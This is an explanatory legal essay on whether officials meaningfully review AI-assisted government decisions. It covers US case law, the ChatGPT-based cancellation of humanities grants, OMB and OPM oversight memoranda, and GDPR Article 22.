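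The Supreme Court considered how real such approval must be in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private company estimates what the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, its rules treat the figures as approved. A federal appeals court had found the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because the FCC seemed to accept the company's figures routinely. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It regarded the company as an adviser because the company had to follow the FCC's policies and the FCC could change its figures.

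An agency could make the same argument about software whose results take effect unless an official objects. Under the Constitution, the power to object seems to matter more than how often anyone uses it. The D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber stamps concerned what statutes allow, so it still stands. It is the best precedent in this area for challenging a decision that an official approved without reading, but it applies only if the agency adopted an outsider's work.

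### Officers of the United States

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint federal "officers", who hold continuing positions and exercise significant authority. The most senior officers also need the Senate's consent.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had chosen the judge who heard a case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer, so the Commission itself should have appointed him. Lucia won a new hearing without having to show that the judge had made a mistake. The new hearing had to be before a different judge, because the Court did not expect the first one to consider the case as if he had never decided it.

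*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who had canceled Arthrex's patent on a surgical device. No superior in the executive branch could overturn their rulings, and the Court held that only an officer confirmed by the Senate could make the final decision. It therefore let the director of the patent office review the rulings, but said the director did not have to review every one. The director's post was vacant when Arthrex asked for a review, and the official standing in refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2022.

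Nobody can appoint a computer program to an office. If the patent office let AI issue final rulings, a company that lost could argue that no officer had exercised the government's power. The patent office would reply that the program was a tool and that the director could overturn anything it produced. *Arthrex* supports that reply, since it allows the director to leave nearly every ruling alone without even signing it. The Appointments Clause also has little bearing on employees without significant authority, such as clerks who process claims, and an agency could probably replace them with software without raising any question about appointments.

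### "The one who decides must hear"

The Supreme Court came close to requiring officials to do their own thinking in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had limited what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first, and the agents complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyze it, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

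The Secretary then had to testify. He said he had "dipped into" a record of more than 10,000 pages, read the agents' brief and talked to his staff. In 1938, the Court ruled against him again, this time because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. The dispute reached the Court for the fourth time in 1941, after lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The Court said he should never have had to answer, and compared him to a judge, who may not be cross-examined about how he reached a ruling.

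The first and fourth *Morgan* decisions are both still law. Where a statute requires a full hearing, an official must consider the evidence, but a challenger usually can't ask whether she did. The Australian judges in *Tickner* could examine what the minister had read, but an American court would normally refuse to.

Under the first *Morgan* decision, a court might also treat a language model's summary like a summary by staff, as long as the official considered it before deciding. Someone affected by the agency's decision could object that an untested model is not a "competent" subordinate. That objection is about the model's quality, so it would weaken as models improved.

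### What a court gets to see

Three other rules make it difficult to find out how much work a person did. The first is the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the government wanted to undo its own sale of thousands of patents seized from Germans during the First World War. It argued that Frank Polk, who had authorized the sale, did not know the important facts, but the Supreme Court presumed that he did. The same presumption applies to an official who approves a machine's recommendation.

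The record rule makes the presumption hard to rebut because it normally confines a court to the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles. Suppose an agency's software logs show that an official opened a 60-page file for 20 seconds before approving a denial. The agency could argue that the log doesn't belong in the record because the official did not consider it when she made the decision. If that argument succeeded, the record would contain the file but not the log, and the court would presume that she had read the file.

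Agencies can also withhold documents under the deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice, drafts and internal debate that lead up to a decision so that staff can speak frankly. An agency would probably claim the privilege for officials' prompts and the model's drafts, although that reason does not apply to text a model wrote. The D.C. Circuit has held that deliberative documents are not part of the record, so agencies there often do not have to list them.

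A court can sometimes look further. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary had not explained why he thought there was none. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a review of the full record and said that the trial judge could require officials to testify if the record did not explain the decision. If the agency has made formal findings, however, the Court said that a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before anyone may question the officials.

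This condition is hard to meet because the agency holds most of the evidence of bad faith. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered the government to hand over more evidence too early, and accepted the order only because of what the evidence then revealed. The Court had also blocked lawyers from questioning the Commerce Secretary under oath.

*Overton Park* also gives agencies a reason to use AI for explanations. The Secretary's officials could be questioned because he had not explained his decision. An agency with a language model can attach several pages of findings to every decision. A challenger who wants to question its officials will then have to show bad faith, even though an official who trusted the model too much may have acted in good faith.

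### How the humanities grants ended

The National Endowment for the Humanities funds research, books, archives and documentaries. By law, its chairperson awards the grants with the advice of a council of 26 private citizens, and must normally wait for the council's recommendation on each application. Panels of scholars and the agency's staff assess the application before the council makes its recommendation. McMahon recounts that chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time because they trust this process. So chairs had long relied on other people's work when they signed, but those people included experts in the field, and the chair could reject their advice.

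In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on DEI and some related subjects. The agency's staff rated how closely each grant made under President Biden was connected to these subjects. On March 12, two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged research in the humanities. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a filing by one of the plaintiffs, Cavanaugh reported to DOGE's leaders every week on savings from canceled grants and contracts.

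Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the matches into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". For each grant that the agency's staff had marked as unrelated to DEI, he then pasted the short description into ChatGPT with his question about DEI and instructions to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

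ChatGPT's answers were often absurd. One scholar was writing a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes and waste programs. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced local officials, and added "#DEI". It also flagged a project to digitize old medical books with paper flaps, saying this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and a documentary about Jewish women in slave labor during the Holocaust, saying it would amplify "marginalized voices".

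Fox put these answers into the lists he gave Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that they came from ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. He noticed that some of the explanations made no sense. On March 31, Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and asked whether he was still on their side. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

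McDonald replied on April 1 that there was no justification for canceling a grant where the explanation showed no connection to DEI, but he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and sent them from addresses outside the agency, with "/s/ Michael McDonald" typed at the bottom. McDonald testified that he had not typed it. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

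### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds in May 2026. The terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had punished grantees for views it associated with DEI. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the government had sorted grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits without a legitimate reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. DOGE also had no legal authority to end the grants.

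The ruling on authority came in a narrow kind of lawsuit that lets a court stop officials who plainly exceed their powers, even if no statute provides for the suit. Congress had given the power over grants to the chairperson and none to DOGE. The president's orders could not give DOGE that power, because a president cannot create powers that Congress has withheld. The orders also told DOGE's staff only to advise agency heads. In a separate dispute over DOGE's records, the government had assured the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", and McMahon quoted that assurance against the government.

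The government insisted that McDonald had made the decision, and McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon did not believe it and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald had told DOGE in writing that the decision was theirs, DOGE had overruled him, and other agency officials had told grantees that DOGE canceled their awards. McMahon also relied on McDonald's testimony that he didn't know why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. In her view, someone who cannot explain such choices "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority".

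This is the closest an American court has come to rejecting nominal sign-off of a machine's work. But Fox and Cavanaugh, not ChatGPT, took over McDonald's power, and McMahon would have had the same reason to rule against them if they had read every application and written careful notes on each. She did not hold that agencies are barred from using AI to choose grants, or that a person must review each AI answer.

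On the constitutional claims, the government argued that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon still found that the government had violated the First Amendment, and she wrote repeatedly that "the Government, using ChatGPT," had classified a project as DEI. This treats the software as a tool and makes its user responsible for what it produces. That helps people harmed by a decision made with AI, because the agency cannot blame the software. It also helps agencies, because challengers cannot argue that a tool has usurped an official's power.

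The grantees had also argued under the APA that the government acted arbitrarily by ending grants in bulk without considering each one. That claim could have led to a ruling on the use of ChatGPT itself, but McMahon did not decide it. The government said that grant disputes were contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Supreme Court had supported that view for at least some APA claims in two emergency orders in 2025. The Authors Guild and the scholars who sued with it conceded that the orders seemed to block their APA claim. McMahon held that she could hear the other claims. Since these already entitled the grantees to everything they sought from her, she left the APA question for the Supreme Court.

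She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and restore the grants, and let the case cover all of the roughly 1,400 grantees, according to the Authors Guild. The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, does not appear to have ruled as of early December. On its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, describes the appeal as a dispute about equal protection. If the appeals court upheld the judgment on that ground or under the First Amendment, it might not need to consider who had the authority to end the grants.

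### How the evidence came out

The grantees nearly lost on the question of authority. In July 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations because they probably violated the First Amendment, but she found that the grantees had not shown that DOGE had likely exceeded its powers. At that point she knew little about DOGE's part in the terminations and nothing about ChatGPT's.

The government had submitted 27 documents as the full administrative record for more than 1,400 terminations. None of the documents explained how the grants were chosen or mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025, McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to hand over DOGE's documents. She also let the grantees' lawyers question Fox, Cavanaugh and agency officials under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents but held back 96 as privileged. The Civil Rights Litigation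 Clearinghouse reports that in February 2026 she ordered it to produce those too.

Three things made this possible. The original record was too thin for anyone to review the decision from it. McDonald had already said in a sworn statement that DOGE was involved, so the grantees could point to specific documents that had to exist. They also had a serious free speech claim, which made the government's motives relevant. A family that loses food benefits usually has none of these advantages and rarely has a team of lawyers.

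McDonald tried to use his judgment by objecting, and his objections also produced the clearest proof that he had lost control. If he had approved the lists without comment, there would have been no email calling the decision DOGE's and no recommendation for DOGE to reject.

### When the right person signs

Suppose the agency tries again without DOGE. A confirmed chairperson asks the agency's own staff to run every grant through a language model, which writes a page of reasons for each termination it recommends. The chairperson receives 1,400 recommendations, reads none of them and signs them all herself.

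Grantees could still argue that the terminations punish their views, or that the statute doesn't let even a chairperson cancel grants for such reasons. But they would have a much weaker claim that the wrong person had decided, because the chairperson holds the power, no outsider took part in the decision, and she did sign the terminations. A court would presume that she knew what she was signing. The rule against rubber-stamping an outsider's decision would not obviously apply to the agency's own software. The first *Morgan* decision might help them if the statute required a hearing before a grant could end, but the humanities statute requires one only for certain grants to states.

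McMahon's remark about a decision-maker who cannot explain the choices would fit this chairperson. But to use it, the grantees would have to question her under oath, which the fourth *Morgan* decision normally prevents. Because of the 1,400 pages of reasons, they would also first need strong evidence of bad faith.

The officer who denied Ruth Hale's food benefits after half a minute was also authorized to decide, and she made the decision in her own name. A rule about who holds the power to decide would have stopped a contractor or an unsupervised program from denying the claim, but it would not have made the officer ask about the extra shifts.

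Legislatures can demand more than this. For example, Congress requires a supervisor to approve certain tax penalties in writing, and the humanities statute requires the chairperson to wait for advice from people who know the field. The second kind of rule does more to preserve expertise because it brings in people who have a reason to read the applications. An agency could keep its chairperson, replace everyone who used to advise her, and still satisfy a rule that only names the person in charge.

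## What human oversight do the White House AI memoranda require of US agencies?

US courts seldom examine what an official did before signing a decision, but the president's budget office can order agencies to supervise their AI. Its current memorandum requires human oversight, training for the staff who use the system, and a chance for people harmed by a decision to have a human review it. These requirements apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. Agencies largely decide for themselves whether their use of AI meets this test, and the people affected usually can't challenge that decision in court.

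### Who has to obey a memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issues memoranda on how agencies must manage their money, staff and technology. These are instructions within the executive branch, not statutes or regulations, but the ones on AI have some support from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act added to OMB's powers. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments, cites both laws in response to a commenter who doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke its rules.

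The Biden administration set out its rules in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memorandum binds executive departments and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on risk. Neither memorandum binds the states, even when they run programs with federal money, so the office that denied Ruth Hale's food benefits would not have had to follow either one.

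M-25-21 states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Suppose the immigration service uses an AI tool it never tested to help it decide to reject a company's petition to hire a foreign engineer. The company could not sue the agency for violating the memorandum. It could argue that the rejection was unreasonable under the APA and cite the lack of testing as evidence, but it would have to meet the APA's standard to win.

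That leaves enforcement to OMB. Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit in advance to penalties that no statute or executive order specified.

### What changed in 2025

Under both memoranda, an agency must identify its uses of AI that have serious effects, apply a set of minimum practices to each, and stop any use that does not comply. M-24-10 called the uses with serious effects "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and M-25-21 calls them all "high-impact".

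| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Identify decisions in which AI may not act without additional human oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable" for the use | Weakened |
| Operator training | Periodic training, including on automation bias | Periodic training on interpreting output and managing risks | Kept, but automation bias dropped |
| Notice | Tell people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them | No such duty | Dropped |
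| Appeal | Timely human consideration, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Mostly kept |
| Opting out | A human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible | Dropped for ordinary use |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same test | Kept |
| Duty to stop | Stop non-compliant use by December 1, 2024, without an extension or waiver | Stop non-compliant use from April 3, 2026, without a waiver | Kept, with a new deadline and an exemption for pilots |

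M-24-10's requirements for notice, appeal and opting out applied only to rights-impacting AI, such as a system that determines who gets a benefit. They also had exceptions; for example, an agency did not have to offer a human alternative to AI it used solely to detect fraud.

M-24-10 required agencies to work out in advance which decisions their AI could not make alone. M-25-21 dropped that step, the most concrete in the oversight clause, and requires suitable oversight, which could mean a specialist who examines every case or a manager who looks at a monthly chart. Neither memorandum sets a minimum time for review or requires the reviewer to be able to do the job without the AI.

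M-25-21 no longer mentions automation bias, people's tendency to favor a computer's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. An agency may still train its staff to resist it. Under the new memorandum, someone who loses a benefit can ask for a human review but may not know that AI had any part in the decision. The APA requires the agency to explain a denial, but does not specifically require it to mention its software.

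The loss of the opt-out matters most for in-house expertise. An agency that must offer a human alternative needs people who can handle a case from start to finish without the AI. A few employees might have been enough if few people opted out, and M-24-10 let an agency waive the duty if it would cause undue hardship or make the service less fair. Still, no other clause in either memorandum gave agencies as direct a reason to keep such employees. M-25-21 keeps the opt-out only for small, temporary pilots, which are exempt from the minimum practices.

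The two memoranda use the same words for the waiver test, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the new test as more permissive. Under both, only an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days.

The 2025 memorandum made it easier to avoid the practices without a waiver. Both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes to have serious effects. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that the presumption was wrong for a listed use. The officer had to document a risk assessment first and report the decision to OMB. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make this decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The memorandum does not bar the manager who wants the tool from being that official, though the chief AI officer can overrule the decision.

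### What makes AI "a principal basis"?

Suppose an AI system recommends that the Department of Veterans Affairs deny a disability claim, and an official approves the denial. Losing the claim is a serious effect, so whether the system is high-impact depends on whether its recommendation was a principal basis for the denial.

Neither memorandum defines "principal". The "a" in "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have several, so the recommendation might count even if the official also read the medical file. M-25-21 adds that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a signature alone should not take a system outside the rules. But it also notes in a footnote that AI can help with a listed type of decision without being a principal basis for it. OMB does not explain how much help would make the AI a principal basis.

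An agency could apply the test in at least two ways. It could ask whether the official would have decided differently without the recommendation, or whether the evidence in the file justifies the decision without it. In an easy case, both tests give the same result. But suppose the medical evidence is mixed, the AI recommends denial, and the official would have accepted either recommendation. The file could justify the denial, but the AI's recommendation determined the outcome. This can happen more often when the law leaves more discretion, because the file will support more than one result.

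The list of presumed uses, which includes decisions on federal benefits, immigration and federal jobs, is less helpful than it was. In M-24-10, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" such decisions. In M-25-21, it covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for them, so an agency has to answer the difficult question of whether its AI is a principal basis before it knows whether the presumption applies. Neither list includes writing regulations. The AI-drafted brake rule might still count as high-impact because it affects safety, but the Transportation Department would have to decide that itself.

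Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, finds that agencies often treat a tool as low-impact because it does not directly make the decision, even though it can still have a large effect on the outcome (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks raises a similar problem.

### The hiring guidance

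The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explained the test in more detail in August 2026. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) encourages agencies to use more AI as they try to cut the average hiring time to 80 days. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that the guidance was for "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM consulted OMB, but the guidance is not an official OMB ruling, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

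In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM calls this test "functional, not formal". It reasons that the official's own review, rather than human involvement alone, then provides the justification for the decision, so the decision no longer depends on the AI.

Suppose an agency is hiring an accountant, and an AI system recommends rejecting one applicant, Maria, on the grounds that she lacks the required coursework. If a personnel specialist reads Maria's transcript, compares it with the requirement and records her own conclusion, the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. If the specialist only approves the recommendation or repeats the AI's reasons without checking them, OPM would treat the AI as a principal basis "notwithstanding the nominal review step".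 The agency would then have to apply the minimum practices or obtain a waiver.

OPM applies the same reasoning to other parts of hiring. AI that drafts a job announcement is usually not high-impact if an official revises and adopts the text. The same is true of AI that checks for missing documents before a job offer, as long as someone verifies any problem that could keep the applicant from getting the job. Statistics about past hiring are not high-impact either, unless the agency later uses them to make a decision about a particular person.

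The guidance is less clear about scoring. AI can score applicants without being high-impact if each score follows from the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official can check how the AI arrived at it. OPM expects the official to consider the whole application, but also lets her review the scoring "in summary form". If the agency interviews the 20 highest-scoring of 400 applicants, she may read those 20 applications closely and only skim a table for the other 380, so the AI would have the most influence over the 380.

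### Real review or a record of it?

OPM tells agencies to treat an AI tool as high-impact if officials simply ratify its output in practice. This is stricter than the usual approach of the courts, which presume that an official read the file. An agency that reviews applications properly can avoid the extra rules for high-impact tools, so in theory the guidance gives agencies a reason to review them substantively.

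But properly reviewing the 400 applications would take a specialist 100 hours at 15 minutes each, while approving each recommendation in 30 seconds would take her less than three and a half hours. AI can also speed up proper review, for example by pointing her to the right page of Maria's transcript. Even so, the agency has an 80-day target to meet, and it would save the most time through the quick approvals that the guidance is supposed to rule out.

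An agency also classifies a tool before most of the reviews happen. OPM provides a model form on which an official describes the workflow, marks it as high-impact or not, and gives a "concise explanation". Specialists may then handle thousands of applications under that classification. OPM wants the agency to reconsider the classification if tests or audits show that the reviews aren't working as described. But the evidence of a real review is largely what the specialist writes in the file, and a language model could write an "independent" conclusion for her that cites the correct page of the transcript. The guidance does not require her to form a view before she sees the AI's recommendation, or require the agency to track how often she disagrees with it.

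M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI tools before use, monitor them afterward and train their operators. An agency can avoid these duties by documenting that its officials review a tool's output independently. If the officials don't do so, the agency may have no monitoring program to reveal the failure.

OPM still wants agencies to sample results for accuracy, especially where the AI's output would eliminate an applicant. Agencies must also keep hiring decisions auditable and preserve ways for rejected applicants to seek reconsideration. OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring. An auditor could detect copying by comparing the specialists' reasons with the AI's drafts, but the guidance gives applicants no right to demand such a comparison.

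The drafts may also be gone by then. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether a prompt or an output counts as a federal record depends on how the agency uses it, including whether the agency relies on it for a decision. Once agencies have produced the next version, they may destroy some of the prompts and outputs that do count as records.

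Anex-Ries considers the guidance generally a step forward because it gives agencies clear instructions. However, FedScoop reports that he worries agencies can use AI to assess and recommend applicants without following the minimum practices, even though its recommendations will probably weigh heavily in the decision. He also points out that the high-impact label does not ban a tool. An agency confident in its reviewers could accept the label and do the testing and training.

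### What agencies have disclosed

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses by January 28 and a summary of any waivers by April 3. Agencies can withhold some uses from the public for legal reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment.

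For each high-impact system in full use, an agency must report in the inventory whether it has tested the system, assessed its effects, arranged an independent review, trained the operators and set up monitoring and appeals. OMB does not ask who reviews the output, how long they spend on it or how often they change it. An agency could therefore answer every question truthfully without revealing whether its human reviewers do more than quickly sign off. It does not have to answer the risk questions for tools it has classified as not high-impact. It can also report some common uses, such as summarizing long reports or writing first drafts, once for the whole agency.

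Langevin compared the compliance plans of four agencies, most of them published in September and October 2025. The Department of Labor and the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., expected to need no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose in their plans whether they had any. An agency with few waivers is not necessarily complying well, because it needs no waiver for a tool it has classified as outside the rules.

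Langevin expects smaller agencies to struggle because they have fewer people who understand both AI and the agency's work. A 2023 study that Langevin cites could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. It also found that nearly half of agencies had not published an AI inventory despite evidence that they used machine learning. Those results predate both memoranda, but M-25-21 relies even more on agencies to manage their own compliance.

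Staff cuts could make oversight harder to provide. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. He was giving his own view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

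Under M-25-21, an agency using a high-impact AI tool must provide suitable oversight, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool. A staff shortage does not automatically excuse the agency, but its chief AI officer might accept that finding enough reviewers would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is a valid ground for a waiver.

A new Department of Homeland Security policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Experts expressed alarm about this. The policy probably does not expand the department's power to waive OMB's practices, because M-25-21 sets its own test for those waivers. But one official could now lift any additional limits the department has placed on itself.

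### Later memoranda and AI agents

OMB issued another AI memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and objectivity first and do not favor "ideological dogmas" (GovExec, 2025). It mainly covers what the models write rather than who checks it. M-25-21 was still on the White House list of memoranda in July 2026. As of early December, OMB does not appear to have issued a memorandum specifically on AI agents.

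M-25-21 applies to fully autonomous systems, so an AI agent that ended someone's federal benefits on its own would clearly be high-impact. It is harder to classify an agent that collects the evidence, chooses which documents to put in the file and drafts a decision for an official to approve. The official could read every page and reach her own conclusion, which would probably count as independent review under OPM's reasoning. But she would not notice what the agent had left out unless she knew enough about such cases.

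## When does European data protection law forbid a decision without a human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids agencies and companies to make serious decisions about people by computer alone. An official's signature protects an agency less than it would in the United States, because European regulators and courts ask whether the signer had any real influence on the result. But the ban covers only decisions about individuals, and a national legislature can lift it for its agencies by passing a law that also protects the people affected. A government can therefore often automate tax or benefits decisions openly, without having an official sign them.

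### What the article covers

The GDPR has governed the use of personal data (information about an identifiable person) since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this right as a ban, which an agency can break even if nobody complains. The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

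The Court defines "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated credit score. The Dutch data protection authority's opinion for the government, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), takes a similar view. It treats any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision, even if it is not one under Dutch administrative law.

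The effect on the person is often harder to judge. A tax assessment, a fine or a permit always qualifies because it changes someone's legal position. Other effects qualify only if they are significant. In the Dutch authority's view, a request for more information or a routine check is normally not significant. Automatically sharing a person's fraud-risk label with other agencies probably is, because those agencies could impose consequences of their own. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that automated decisions had significantly affected Ola and Uber drivers, because the decisions affected how much work they got or included accusations that could cost them their taxi licenses.

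The decision must also concern a particular person. Article 22 would not stop a transport ministry from issuing a rule on train brakes that AI had written and no official had read, because such a rule applies to every railroad. The article also does not cover fining a railroad company or refusing it a license, because companies have no rights under the GDPR. It can therefore protect human judgment in a benefits, tax or immigration office, but it does little to protect human judgment at a safety regulator that deals mainly with companies. Police and prosecutors come under a separate EU directive with a similar ban.

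### When national law allows automation

The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorizes it. Agencies mostly need the last exception, since people don't usually receive benefits or pay taxes under a contract. The authorizing law must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. In a disability case, for example, the agency would generally need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

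According to the CJEU, the safeguards must include sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination. People must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 guarantees those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but the Court relied on the regulation's preamble to require them in national laws too.

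These safeguards allow human review to happen after the decision. If a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year by computer and 2% of applicants ask for human review, it needs enough staff to review 2,000 cases. The reviewers would need to be skilled, because people are more likely to object when their case is unusual, but the office could let most of its other caseworkers go.

Dutch law lifts the ban for agencies in general, but not for decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The government intended the exception for decisions that leave officials little discretion, such as granting child benefit or adjusting student aid when a parent's income changes. The Dutch authority gives the example of a system that selects cases above a certain amount. This is profiling if the system selects them because larger amounts tend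 to be riskier, but not if a different legal rate applies above that amount, because the system is then only applying the law to a known fact.

A law like this would probably let software handle part of Ruth Hale's case but not all of it. Software could add up her pay slips and compare the total with the limit. But a system that estimated whether she would work more extra shifts would be profiling her, because it would be predicting something about her economic situation. An agency could avoid profiling by leaving the estimate to an official. It could also ask the legislature to replace the official's discretion over irregular pay with a fixed formula, which would remove the need for the official.

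The Dutch legislature left each agency to devise its own safeguards. The Dutch authority considers that part of the law invalid, because the safeguards are supposed to bind the agency. Agencies must therefore find them in other legislation, usually the general act on administrative procedure. That act requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions and let people object. Before some unfavorable decisions, agencies must also let the person respond. The authority concludes that agencies cannot fully automate those decisions, because a system cannot predict what the person will say.

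The act makes an exception for decisions that set an amount to pay or receive, as long as an objection can undo all of the harm. The authority infers that the software must detect cases where an objection might not do so and pass them to a person who can handle them. For example, a large, unexpected bill could force someone into steps they can't reverse. The software must also pass on a case if the agency may hold relevant information that the software can't take into account.

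### When a score is the decision

An agency without an authorizing law could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. The *SCHUFA* judgment makes that harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA about the data it had used. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also pointed out that the lenders made the decisions.

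The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned that borrowers would otherwise be unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe them one because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

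A housing office might use software that gives every applicant a fraud score. If officials refuse 98% of applicants with a high score, the score itself probably counts as the decision under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, even though an official signs each refusal. The office would then need a law that authorizes the automated decision.

The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA was separate from the banks, while the housing office both produces the score and acts on it. Applicants would therefore at least know whom to ask. A court could limit the ruling to cases where one body scores people and another decides, but Austria's top administrative court did not do so when it applied the ruling to a public agency.

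The CJEU also did not say how often officials must follow a score before they draw "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court's conclusion rested on a factual finding about the banks. An office whose officials follow the score in 70% of cases therefore cannot tell from the judgment whether Article 22 applies.

A high rate of agreement also does not prove that officials rely on the score. If the software is good, an official who investigates every applicant thoroughly might also refuse 98 out of 100. Another official could overrule every tenth score at random without reading any files. A court would have to find out what the officials did with the score, which is much harder than counting how often they agreed with it.

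The CJEU does not appear to have considered a language model that drafts a refusal instead of producing a score. Its definition of a decision is probably broad enough to cover a draft that officials almost always adopt. But *When is a decision automated* argues that current legal categories fit poorly when a system assists officials rather than replacing them. An official may use one tool to find documents, another to summarize them and a third to suggest an outcome, and no single output would clearly be the decision.

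### What makes human involvement meaningful

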